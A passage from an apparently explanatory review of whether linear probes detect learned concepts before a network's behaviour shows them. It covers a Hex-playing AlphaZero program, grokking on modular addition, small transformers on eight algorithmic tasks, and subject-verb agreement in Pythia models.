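Jones found a related trade-off, in which a program with more training needs less search to play equally well, until searching a single node is enough. Both results support the idea that training can replace search, but neither study tested individual concepts, so the network might have become stronger without learning the concept of a bridge.

The explanation is also incomplete for Lovering and colleagues' program. Its search procedure stays the same throughout training, with 64 nodes at every checkpoint, and only the network's weights change. Any improvement in the search's pass rate must therefore come from a change in the network. Unlike Anthony and colleagues' first search, this one could not be a source of knowledge independent of any network.

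One likely explanation is that the network first became better at judging positions in general. A 64-node search can't explore every option deeply on a board with dozens of open cells, and an untrained value head may steer it away from the winning move. A better value head would help the search find B, even without encoding bridges specifically. Alternatively, the network might already have encoded some information about bridges, but too little for the probe to meet the 5 per cent criterion. Lovering and colleagues note that the value head could in principle have learned the concepts first and passed them to the search. They reject this order because the probes improved later, so their argument depends on the probes detecting the concepts promptly.

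### What the policy head does without search

To compare readability with the network's own behaviour, we need the policy head's results with search turned off. Lovering and colleagues measured them, but did not give a separate date for the policy head when they compared onsets.

| Measure | What it tests | First improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Search's score for the correct move | Network and search | Earliest |
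| Search chooses the correct move | Network and search | About halfway through the checkpoints |
| Policy head chooses the correct move | Network alone | After the search; no separate onset given |
| Probe detects the template | Network alone | After the first behavioural improvement |

The policy head and the probe both improved after the search did, but it is unclear which of the two improved first. Networks are usually expected to represent a concept before acting on it, and Hex would fit that expectation if the probe improved first. It would be much more surprising if the policy head did, because the network would then be making the correct reply while a linear probe could not yet detect the template. The safest conclusion is that the whole program solved these positions before the probes clearly improved. Lovering and colleagues similarly attribute the behavioural gains to the search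 and the gains in probe accuracy to the network.

### How far the order depends on the measurements

The 5 per cent criterion favours behaviour because the behavioural test and the probe have different chance levels. If 50 cells are open, a random move has a 2 per cent chance of being the one correct reply to a bridge attack. The probe has only two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy, and Lovering and colleagues plot its accuracy on a scale that starts at 60 per cent.

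The definition allows the criterion to mean either 5 percentage points or 5 per cent of the baseline. Suppose a probe starts at 70 per cent and behaviour at 2 per cent. Under the first reading, behaviour has to cover about a twentieth of the distance to a perfect score and the probe a sixth, so behaviour would meet the criterion first even if both progressed at the same relative pace. The bias is greater under the second reading, because the probe would have to reach 73.5 per cent while behaviour would need only 2.1 per cent, which one extra success in 100 positions would achieve.

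A fairer comparison would use the point where each curve has completed half of its own rise, but Lovering and colleagues do not report those points. Both curves converge near the end of training, so their halfway points may well be closer together than their first improvements.

The averaging may also make the probe date later. Where a concept has both short-term and long-term versions, its probe date averages the two, but the forced positions test only templates connected to the edges. The long-term versions had slightly lower selectivity. If they also became readable later, they would delay the average, and comparing behavior with the short-term probes alone would show a smaller gap.

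The percentages of training progress appear to count checkpoints, which Jones saved at exponentially growing amounts of computation. If the computation doubled from each checkpoint to the next, the tenth of 20 would come after only about a thousandth of the total. "Halfway" therefore does not mean half the training steps, and equal gaps on the plots can stand for very different amounts of training. The spacing does not change the order of two events at different checkpoints.

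These problems make the size of the lead uncertain and weaken the evidence for its direction. The search's advantage over the policy head is better supported, because both were tested on the same positions and had to choose the same moves. This advantage is also expected, since the search starts from the network's output and can look ahead.

Lovering and colleagues did not test whether failing to represent a bridge on a particular board causes the program to fail to use it there. They also acknowledge that in all their forced positions, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so a program could do well by learning to interrupt such chains. They point out, however, that it would still have to use the template to do so, and that pass rates differed somewhat between concepts.

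To test for a causal role, researchers could remove the information about bridges from the network's activations and see whether the policy head stops choosing the correct reply. Repeating the test with the search turned on would show whether lookahead can compensate for the missing information. To test whether the concept originates in the search's choices, researchers could train a new network without those choices in bridge positions, then check whether bridges still become readable.

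## Grokking: structure that forms while test accuracy is still flat

In Hex, AlphaZero's search made it hard to tell what the network itself had learned. Small networks trained on arithmetic use no search, and researchers have reverse-engineered some of them. Many of these networks show grokking. They answer all their training cases correctly early on, stay near chance on unseen cases for thousands of steps, and then quickly become almost perfect on those too. Structure that the rule requires starts to form while test accuracy is still flat, but most of the evidence comes from measures that rely on knowledge of the correct answers or the finished network. The two studies that tracked trained linear probes through grokking did not find that the probes improved before test accuracy did.

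### The task and the delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Every update used all the training pairs, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) is the same as a training step.

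The network soon answered the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent. A network can memorize the 3,830 training pairs as separate facts, but this doesn't help it answer the test pairs. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok.

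### The algorithm in the trained network

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is a frequency of the form 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Increasing a by 113 adds exactly k full turns, so 120 and 7 have equivalent angles, and adding angles adds the numbers modulo 113.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Its embedding, a table that turns each number into a list of 128 activations, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and neuron layers then combine them:

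cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so a linear readout can compute the score as a weighted sum of the two quantities from the previous step. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would still score 0.998, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Only the correct answer gets the maximum from all five.

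The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong. The readout depends almost entirely on ten directions in the neuron activations, two per frequency. Along each direction, a single term, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), explains 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did worse without these ten directions than if it had given every answer the same probability, and that its loss halved when they removed everything else.

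### What a linear probe can read before the multiplication

A probe can read the two numbers' cosines and sines from the embedding even before training, so being able to read them is little evidence of learning. The untrained embedding gives each of the 113 numbers a random list of 128 entries, which is enough for a probe fitted on every number to read cos(wa) perfectly. Training changes how much of the embedding consists of cosines and sines at a few frequencies.

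The sum is different because computing cos(w(a + b)) requires multiplying cosines and sines of wa and wb. For any fixed a, a + b takes every value modulo 113 exactly once as b varies, so cos(w(a + b)) averages zero. The same is true for any fixed b. A linear probe on the two embeddings can only add a function of a to a function of b. Over all pairs, that total is uncorrelated with cos(w(a + b)), so the best possible r² is zero. Once the network has multiplied the cosines and sines, a linear probe can read cos(w(a + b)) directly.

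A probe that picks one of the 113 answers can do better than this suggests. It could give each answer c the score c(a + b) − c²/2, which is highest at c = a + b as long as the sum is below 113. This is ordinary addition, and it gets 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs right, just over half. No such probe can get every pair right, because averaged over all pairs it gives the correct answer the same score as the next number up, so the correct answer cannot always score highest. Still, a probe could score about 50 per cent on an untrained network using only the identities of the two numbers, much as He and colleagues' probes compared numbers by themselves.

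### Three phases, and where the jump falls

Nanda and colleagues used two measures to follow the algorithm through training. For the restricted loss, they wrote the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b. They kept only a constant and the 20 terms for the five final frequencies, then measured how well these predicted the answers. For the excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies and measured how well the remaining scores predicted the training answers. A rise in the excluded loss means the network has come to depend on the algorithm even for pairs it had memorised.

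| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; restricted loss and test loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; test loss stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling; test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

Test accuracy jumps during the cleanup phase. Nanda and colleagues argue that by then the network already has the general algorithm and is losing the memorised solution.

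A simplified example shows how a network could contain a working rule and still fail the test. Suppose the score for each answer is the sum of a part from the algorithm and a part from memorisation. For an unseen pair, the algorithm puts the correct answer 3 points ahead of the others, but the memorised part adds unrelated amounts, including 10 points for some wrong answer, so the network picks that answer. As the algorithm's part grows and weight decay shrinks the memorised part, the correct answer eventually gets the highest score. This happens for most pairs at about the same time, so accuracy jumps even though both parts changed gradually.

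Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this replacement happens because weight decay favours the general solution, which takes longer to learn but is more efficient, producing larger scores from weights of the same overall size. This explanation cannot cover every case, since other researchers have produced grokking in modular addition without weight decay, while the weights were growing.

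The restricted loss begins to fall up to 8,000 epochs before test accuracy jumps, but this gap does not measure how early a linear probe could read the rule. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone studying the network at epoch 5,000 would not know which five frequencies to keep. Filtering the scores for all pairs together also averages out much of the memorised noise, which remains when a probe is applied to a single pair. The restricted loss could therefore improve well before a probe could predict the answer to an individual unseen pair.

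The measure also changes faster when test accuracy does, with a visible bend where grokking begins. Its lead over test accuracy would be long if measured from the first sign of change, but much shorter if measured between the steepest parts of the two curves. Nanda and colleagues add that they cannot predict from their measures when the jump will come.

### Which cases the probe should learn from

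In grokking, the usual way to test a probe can give the probe information that the network never had, a problem that did not arise with the chess concepts. The probe's label is the answer the network is learning to give, and the question is whether training has produced a rule that works on pairs the network has never seen.

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on 80 per cent of the 8,939 pairs the network has not seen and tests it on the remaining 20 per cent. The test is fair in the ordinary sense that the probe has not seen the test pairs, but the network and the probe together have learned from about 10,980 pairs, or 86 per cent of the table. Nanda and colleagues found that networks given enough training pairs learn modular addition without any delay between training and test accuracy. A probe fitted on thousands of extra answers might similarly learn much of the rule itself, even from activations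 that had not yet captured it.

It is fairer to fit the probe on the network's own training pairs and test it on the rest, because the probe and the network's readout then learn from the same answers. If the probe succeeds on the unseen pairs while the network fails, the rule can already be read from the activations, but the network's readout does not yet use it.

This probe can also miss a rule that is present, because the activations for training pairs may carry strong traces of the memorised answers. The probe can fit those traces instead of a weaker signal from the general algorithm, as the readout does. High accuracy on unseen pairs is therefore good evidence that the rule is readable, but low accuracy is inconclusive. Penalising large weights in the probe reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A researcher could fit both kinds of probe at every checkpoint, including step 0.

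Probing for a task the network wasn't trained on can avoid part of the difficulty. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, froze networks trained on modular addition and fitted probes to predict (a − b) mod 113, using a new split of the pairs. The networks had never trained on subtraction, so they had no memorised answers to it. Late in training, the probes predicted subtraction better from networks that had grokked than from networks trained in a way that avoided grokking. This suggests that the grokked networks had learned reusable features, but it does not show when they learned the addition rule.

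### Trained probes on handwritten digits

Both studies that tracked trained probes over time used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Networks do not normally grok on MNIST, so researchers produce the delay by starting with unusually large weights and using only a small part of the training data.

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained 12-layer networks for 100,000 steps, starting from weights eight times the normal size. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe on the network's training images and scored it on the test images, which is the fairer of the two methods. In all three cases plotted, probe accuracy rose at every layer as the network's test accuracy rose. With one of the larger training sets, test accuracy improved in two surges.

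Fan and colleagues don't report when probe accuracy and test accuracy start to rise, so their curves could hide a short lead by either one. Their result is still evidence against a long period in which the final hidden state supports good digit recognition and only the readout lags. In that case, probe accuracy at the last layer would rise well before test accuracy.

Chou and colleagues probed the final hidden state of a smaller network, which they trained on 1,000 images from initial weights six times the normal size. They fitted the probe on the same images as the network and used strong weight decay to discourage memorisation. The probe's accuracy fell before the network's test accuracy rose. The hidden states were becoming less useful for recognising digits, and the readout was fitting the training images too closely. With normal initial weights and more training images, both the delay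 and these problems disappeared.

Chou and colleagues call this case "spurious" grokking, because the delay came from damage done by an unusual training set-up. Fan and colleagues may have got a different result because of the depth of the networks, the number of images or other details of training. The probe did not improve first in either case.

MNIST is also a poor substitute for modular addition. A linear classifier can recognise most of the digits from raw pixels, so a probe can score well on a network that has learned little. In modular addition, the network has to compute products that are not in the input before any linear probe can read the full answer. A fairly fitted probe is therefore most informative on an arithmetic task, but published studies of these tasks have mainly tracked other measures.

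### Structural measures on arithmetic tasks

For modular addition and two similar tasks, Chou and colleagues measured how robustly a linear boundary separates the hidden states for different answers. They projected the hidden states onto random subspaces with fewer dimensions and checked whether a linear boundary still separated two answers. Their measure, the critical dimension, is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which it does so at least half the time. A lower value means the two groups are easier to separate.

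The other tasks were composing permutations of five objects and computing the parity of three unknown positions in a list of 40. Chou and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each task, three times each. In every combination of task and network, about 20 to 80 per cent of the fall in critical dimension for training cases, and 5 to 50 per cent for test cases, came before grokking began. They place the start of grokking early, so some of the fall came before the jump in test accuracy. On two of the tasks, grokking starts when test accuracy passes 5 per cent of its eventual maximum.

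The figures for test cases matter more here, and the lowest are small. If the critical dimension fell from 40 to 20 over training, 5 per cent of the drop would be one dimension. The measure also uses the correct labels of the test cases to define the groups it separates, so those groups could move apart even if a boundary fitted on the training cases would not classify them correctly. The figures support gradual improvement before the jump, but they do not show that the answer was already readable.

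Chou and colleagues also examined how the readout would change if training continued from each checkpoint. During the delay, the hidden states favoured changes that fitted the training cases over the test cases. This bias was much weaker in networks that did not grok. They conclude that the hidden states improve slowly while the readout quickly adapts to the training data. This fits the simplified example above, in which a general signal grows but memorised scores still determine the output.

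Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, found a closer match between structure and behaviour. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted its 256-dimensional embeddings of the numbers along the two directions in which they varied most. The embeddings showed no pattern while test accuracy was flat, but formed a circle when the transformer generalised.

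Liu and colleagues show why such structure helps, using a simpler model that adds two embeddings before processing them. Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 is 14, and the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8. The later layers then receive the same input for 5 + 9 and must give the same answer, even if the network never trained on that pair. The share of such matches in the embeddings predicted the simple model's accuracy well.

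The circle in the transformer may have begun to form before it became visible. A plot of the two directions in which the embeddings vary most shows only the dominant structure, so larger, irregular differences between the embeddings could hide a weak circle. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such plots may miss some structure. When they projected the untrained embeddings onto the main directions of the trained ones, they found some of the required arrangement. Their results therefore show when the circle became dominant. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, so they could detect the algorithm while it was still weak.

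Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculate from the task itself, rather than from the finished network, which subspace the embeddings should occupy. For modular addition, this gives the familiar cosine and sine of a single frequency. Their main task is composing permutations of five objects, where each input and answer is one of 120 permutations. The smallest suitable subspace has 16 dimensions, compared with 120 for the full input space.

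They measure alignment, the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in this subspace:

alignment = (‖E₁P‖² + ‖E₂P‖²) / (‖E₁‖² + ‖E₂‖²)

E₁ and E₂ are the embedding tables for the two permutations, and P keeps only the part of each table inside the subspace. Random embeddings have an alignment of about 16/120, or 0.133. An alignment of 1 would mean that both tables lie entirely inside the subspace.

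Over 20 runs, the networks memorised their training pairs by a median of 390 steps but took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95 per cent test accuracy. At the first measurement after that, the median alignment was 0.545, and it later reached 0.905. The embeddings had therefore moved well towards the subspace before generalisation was complete, but they kept changing a great deal afterwards.

Whether structure or behaviour comes first again depends on the criterion. When the network passed the 95 per cent test, the typical embedding had made only slightly more than half of its eventual move from 0.133 to 0.905 (the midpoint is 0.519). A halfway criterion would therefore place structure and behaviour close together, whereas a criterion based on the first clear rise would put structure earlier. Generalisation did not require a fixed level of alignment, since eight of the 20 networks generalised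 fully with final alignments between 0.33 and 0.57.

Some structure that formed during the delay was not enough to solve the task. Every permutation is either even or odd, and the parities of two permutations determine the parity of their composition. At step 10,000, parity made up 96 per cent of the part of the network's scores that followed the group's structure. Knowing the parity of the answer rules out half of the 120 options, so it can raise accuracy from 1 in 120 to at most 1 in 60. A test of parity alone might have shown progress while accuracy on the full answer still looked flat.

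### What happens when researchers change the structure

Even if structure regularly forms first, it might be a side effect of whatever causes generalisation. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) tested this by adding a second training objective to a transformer learning addition modulo 97. The objective pulled together the hidden states of training pairs in the same group and pushed others apart. The "true" condition grouped pairs with the same sum, the "sibling" condition grouped pairs with the same difference, and the "random" condition used arbitrary groups of the same sizes.

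The sibling condition is a useful control because subtraction needs the same ingredients as addition:

cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb)

Only the sign in the middle differs. The objective therefore encourages the right features but the wrong combination of them.

The extra objective also made the weights larger overall, which can affect grokking by itself. To control for this as well, Howe forced ordinary training to follow the same weight sizes as the runs in the true condition.

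| Condition | Runs that reached 95 per cent test accuracy within 50,000 epochs | Fastest run, in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Ordinary training with a method that speeds up grokking | 5 of 5 | 10,300 |
| True groups | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Sibling groups | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | none |
| Ordinary training with matched weight sizes | 0 of 15 | none |

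The content of the groups clearly mattered, since random groups of the same sizes prevented generalisation and the other two kinds usually did not. The benefit of the true groups is less clear. They produced the fastest run, but eight of the 30 runs that used them failed to generalise in time, while every ordinary run succeeded. The median run took 0.8 times as long as its matched ordinary run at the strongest setting, but longer at the two weaker settings. When Howe also held the weights at a smaller size, all ten runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. Smaller weights can speed up grokking without any added structure, so the true groups may not account for all of this gain.

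Howe reports that none of the 95 runs generalised before its structural measures moved. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that structure forms first, because only 51 runs generalised at all and the other 44 could not have been counterexamples. Howe also dated structure from when either of two measures passed a low threshold. One was how much more similar unseen pairs with the same answer were than pairs with different answers, and the other was how far the embedding's waves were concentrated in a few frequencies. Generalisation counted only at 95 per cent test accuracy, so structure would have received the earlier date even if structure and accuracy had started to rise together.

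Jeong and colleagues changed the embeddings more directly, by confining the network to the 16-dimensional subspace from the start. It then reached 95 per cent test accuracy after a median of 150 steps instead of 64,050, and before it had fitted all its training pairs, which took 220 steps. A random subspace of the same size did not work. The right structure can therefore remove the delay, at least when researchers impose it before the network has memorised anything.

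They also paused 20 ordinary runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings to an alignment of 0.7. Counting from the start of training, these networks generalised 2.4 times sooner than without the rotation. A rotation of the same size towards a random subspace made them generalise only 1.1 times sooner. This is good evidence that the embeddings' structure helps determine when the network generalises.

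But the rotated networks still took tens of thousands of steps, even though their alignment after the rotation was higher than the 0.545 typical of networks that had just generalised. Jeong and colleagues' fitted curve implies that a network starting at an alignment of 0.7 would need only about 770. One likely reason for the delay is that the network had memorised its training pairs by step 5,000, and this solution continued to interfere. Rotating the embeddings partway through training also disrupts later layers that had adapted to the old ones. Either way, well-structured embeddings were not enough to produce correct answers while the rest of the network remained unsuited to them.

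## Small transformers trained on eight algorithmic tasks: how much of the probe's lead is real

The grokking studies of arithmetic mostly tracked structural measures rather than trained probes. Billa fitted probes throughout the training of small transformers on addition, multiplication and six other tasks. Just before the models learned a task, the probes scored higher than the models. But for addition and multiplication, most or all of this lead could come from scoring the probe on single tokens and the model on whole answers. Billa also reports that a gap appears only for tasks that are hard for a model of a given size. That finding is based on how many dimensions the hidden states occupy, which doesn't show whether the answer is readable.

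### Tasks, models and checkpoints

Billa trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists of digits, comparing two numbers, telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s (parity), addition, modular arithmetic (finding a remainder) and multiplication. Every task has three levels of difficulty, such as copying three, five or eight digits.

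An input looks like "ADD 23 45 =", and the training loss counts only the tokens after the equals sign. The software generates random examples at every step, so the models have no fixed training set to memorise, unlike in grokking experiments. But the easiest levels have few possible inputs. There are only 100 ways to add two one-digit numbers, so all of them soon appear in training.

Billa saved up to 256 checkpoints per model, one every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that, and tested each checkpoint on 1,000 examples per task and level. A task counts as acquired once it meets Billa's 50 per cent criterion. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, an earlier version of the study, covers five of the model sizes. It reports that the smallest model acquired five-digit copying at step 800 and two-digit addition at step 7,500. The checkpoints can therefore show the order of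 events well for addition, but only roughly for copying.

### Single tokens and whole answers

At each checkpoint, Billa trained a linear probe to predict the correct output token from the last layer's hidden states. The table compares the probe with the smallest model's own output at the last checkpoint before acquisition. The final two columns are an illustrative calculation and do not come from Billa's study.

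| Task | Probe, per token | Model, whole answers | Typical answer length at the middle level | Whole answers expected from the probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.81 | 0.00 | 5 tokens | 0.35 |
| Addition | 0.75 | 0.43 | 3 tokens | 0.42 |
| Multiplication | 0.76 | 0.44 | 3 tokens | 0.44 |

The calculation assumes that the probe's score is an average over all the tokens in an answer and that errors on different tokens are independent. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of k tokens is entirely right with probability p^k. The earlier version uses the same formula to explain why accuracy rises late. A model that gets 80 per cent of digits right, for example, gets only about 41 per cent of four-digit answers right. The formula matters just as much for comparing the model with a probe.

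It removes the gap for addition and multiplication. About 40 per cent of the sums of two-digit numbers have two digits rather than three, as do about a quarter of the products of a two-digit number and a nonzero one-digit number. Allowing for these shorter answers raises the expected scores to 0.48 and 0.47, still close to what the model achieved. The model may have been predicting individual digits about as well as the probe.

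Digit errors may not be independent, in which case the published scores are consistent with a wide range of per-digit accuracies. If the model gets 43 per cent of three-digit answers right, its per-digit accuracy could be anywhere from 0.43, if every digit is wrong in the other answers, to 0.81, if only one digit is wrong in each. The probe's 0.75 lies within that range, so the probe could be well ahead of the model or slightly behind it.

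The formula does not fit the copying results. It predicts whole-answer accuracy of 0.35 at the middle level, 0.53 for three digits and 0.19 for eight, but the model got none of the answers right. A model that made exactly one mistake in every five-digit answer would score 0.80 per token and 0.00 on whole answers, but such a regular pattern is unlikely.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, describe a more plausible way to score zero. They found that small transformers on algorithmic tasks often go through a long plateau in which they have a partial solution but tend to repeat the same output. A model that copied the first of five random digits and then repeated it would get about 28 per cent of the digits right but almost never the whole answer. If Billa's model behaved like this, the probe's lead on copying would be real and large.

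The layout of the answers could still account for part of the probe's lead. If spaces separate the digits and the probe's score includes them, a five-digit answer has nine tokens, four of which are trivial to predict. A score of 0.81 would then mean about 0.66 on the digits alone, and the expected share of fully correct answers would fall from 0.35 to 0.12. This is plausible because the probe scored 0.61 on the untrained network. Guessing digits at random would score 0.10 on the digits alone, but 0.50 if the score also included correctly predicted spaces.

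A direct test would apply the model's own readout to the hidden states used for the probe and check, token by token, whether the correct token gets the highest score. The probe's and the model's scores would then cover the same examples and easy tokens and have the same chance level, so the difference between them would show how much information the readout did not use.

### High baselines and a threshold near chance

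Much of what the probes could read was available before training. The earlier version reports these step-0 baselines and how much each probe improved by the last checkpoint before acquisition:

| Task | Step 0, 405,000 weights | Change before acquisition | Step 0, 85 million weights | Change before acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.61 | +0.20 | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| Reversing | 0.59 | +0.15 | 0.69 | +0.06 |
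| Sorting | 0.76 | +0.14 | 0.88 | +0.11 |
| Comparing | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Parity | 0.87 | +0.02 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Addition | 0.47 | +0.18 | 0.54 | +0.11 |
| Modular arithmetic | 0.63 | +0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.39 | +0.20 | 0.52 | +0.09 |

These figures imply that the smallest model's final probe scores were 0.65 for addition and 0.59 for multiplication, while the later version gives 0.75 and 0.76. The earlier figures are therefore only a rough guide to how much of the later version's scores came from training.

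Spelling can explain the high parity baseline of 0.87, even though an untrained network has not learned to count bits. The models read and write single characters, so they have to spell out "ODD" or "EVEN", and only the first letter depends on the bits. A probe that guessed the first letter and worked out the rest from the preceding letters would get six letters in seven right, or 0.86. The closeness of the two figures also suggests that the probe's score averages over all positions in the answer.

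The comparison task has the same problem, since its answers are "LESS", "EQUAL" and "GREATER". A linear probe can also do part of the comparison itself, as in He and colleagues' number tasks.

The behavioural dates for these two tasks are equally hard to interpret. If the bits are random, a model that always answers "EVEN" gets about half of the parity questions right, which is enough to meet the threshold for acquisition. The date may therefore mark when the model learned the form of the answer rather than parity itself. This could explain why the onsets are so erratic. At the middle level, the model with 25 million weights acquired parity at step 100, while the one with 7.4 million took 3,900 steps. In the later version, the 25-million-weight model acquired the comparing task at step 100, the first checkpoint after the start, so its probe score of 0.97 just before acquisition comes from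 the untrained network.

Measuring at the last checkpoint before acquisition also favours the probe. The model must score below 50 per cent there, because Billa dates acquisition to the first checkpoint where it reaches that threshold, but the probe's score has no such limit. Any probe with a baseline above 50 per cent will therefore appear to lead, even if training never improves it. The size of the gap depends partly on how quickly the model's score rises. A model that improves slowly will be just under the threshold, as with addition at 0.43, whereas copying went from 0.00 to at least 0.50 between two measurements.

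The improvements from the baseline are better evidence that something changed inside the models. They are close to 20 points for addition and multiplication in the smallest model, and they are larger in later layers. In the six-layer model, the probe for multiplication improved by 12 points in the first layer and 24 in the fifth. Training was making the correct tokens easier to read before the models reached 50 per cent accuracy on whole answers. But without the models' accuracy on single tokens, we can't tell whether their output was improving at the same pace.

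### Task difficulty and the number of dimensions

Billa's finding about difficulty comes from a measure called RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states occupies. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through a checkpoint and calculated how far the hidden states at the last layer extended along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If s_i is direction i's share of the total, then

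RankMe = exp(−Σ s_i log s_i)

Two directions with equal shares give a value of 2. If one has 90 per cent and the other 10, the value is about 1.4, because the second direction contributes little. The calculation does not use the correct answers.

In every model, RankMe dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered. By Billa's criterion, RankMe leads behaviour if both the drop and the recovery come before acquisition. In the earlier version, this happened for all three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) at every size, excluding the hardest multiplication in the smallest model, which never reached 50 per cent. The later version's breakdown gives 89 per cent for the models with 25 and 85 million weights. Of the five easier tasks, RankMe led in three at each of the two smallest sizes and in none at the three larger sizes.

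This pattern would arise even if RankMe had nothing to do with any particular task. RankMe drops at about the same time for all eight tasks, mostly within the first 200 steps. It has plenty of time to recover before the model learns a task that takes 5,000 steps, but not one that takes 300. Billa acknowledges that in two of the models, fewer than three RankMe measurements came before the easy tasks were acquired, so a lead could not be detected. Raising the accuracy threshold from 50 to 60 per cent increased the overall rate in the smallest model from 71 to 100 per cent because acquisition then came later.

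A gap can therefore be seen only when a task takes long enough to learn that several checkpoints fall before its onset. The probes don't show that hard tasks go through a longer period in which the answer is readable but unused. Modular arithmetic took thousands of steps, yet its probe improved by at most 6 points before onset, and not at all in the models with 7.4 and 85 million weights. Sorting was easy by Billa's classification, but its probe improved by 11 to 18 points at every size.

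RankMe's lead also depends on the behavioural measure. Onsets based on the probability of the correct answer come sooner, so they shorten the lead, although the earlier version argues that they would lengthen it. In the smallest model, the probability for the hardest multiplication task reached its midpoint at step 1,500, soon after the drop, even though accuracy never reached 50 per cent.

Billa also links the lowest RankMe values to the structure of each task. For modular arithmetic, the minimum was about 2.1 at all five sizes. Billa suggests that two dimensions are enough because the numbers can lie on a circle, as in the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. But the models reached this minimum thousands of steps before they could solve the task at its middle level, so the low value could also mean that the hidden states hardly differed between inputs at that stage.

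An experiment on the two-layer model gives some evidence that the early period affects later learning. Billa kept one layer's weights fixed for the first 1,000 steps. Fixing the second layer delayed the hardest addition task from step 19,500 to step 33,500, and fixing the first brought it forward to step 11,500. Both shifts are larger than the usual variation between runs. However, fixing the first layer delayed modular arithmetic more than fixing the second did, and the six-layer model showed no consistent difference between fixing early and late layers.

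### The 49,000-step gap on Pythia-2.8B

The longest gap Billa reports is 49,000 steps, on Pythia-2.8B. It also comes from RankMe, not a probe. It appears to run from step 1,000, when RankMe had recovered, to step 50,000, when the model got 24 per cent of the answers right, less than half the accuracy Billa required of the small transformers.

Language models go through the early drop regardless of what they later learn to do. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, reports a rapid collapse at the start of training in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and in OLMo, another open family. Gopalani and Hu found a related collapse early in the training of both families, in which the hidden states of different tokens become nearly parallel, and they connect it with repetitive output. Recovery from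 such a collapse may be necessary for almost any skill, so it is little help in predicting when a model will acquire a particular one.

Billa's other Pythia results support this reading. Pythia-410M went through the same drop and recovery without learning the task. In the earlier version, which used different tests, RankMe changed after behaviour did on Pythia-160M, while the two changed in no consistent order on Pythia-410M. On Pythia-2.8B, arithmetic improved markedly around step 65,000 with no distinct change in RankMe.

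## Subject-verb agreement in Pythia language models: readable before the model's own output shows it

Billa's longest gap on Pythia came from RankMe, a measure that does not use the correct answers. He and colleagues instead ran a linear probe and a behavioural test on the same prompts at the same Pythia checkpoints. By step 512 of 143,000, their probe could usually identify whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from Pythia-6.9B's final hidden state, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance level. They argue that the delay is partly due to the model's readout, which is still learning to turn hidden states into scores. For these prompts, there is good evidence that the probe succeeded before the model did. The readout's role is harder to establish, because readouts from later checkpoints also failed to get the right verb from the early hidden states.

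### How a verb's score changes between checkpoints

The score of a token is ℓ = h·w, the dot product of the hidden state h and the token's row w in the readout. Training changes both. He and colleagues split the change in a score between two checkpoints into three terms:

Δℓ = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

Each Δ is the later value minus the earlier one, and h and w are the earlier values. Δh·w is the change if only the hidden state changed, and h·Δw is the change if only the readout did. Δh·Δw is nonzero only when both change. The scores alone aren't enough to determine how large each term is.

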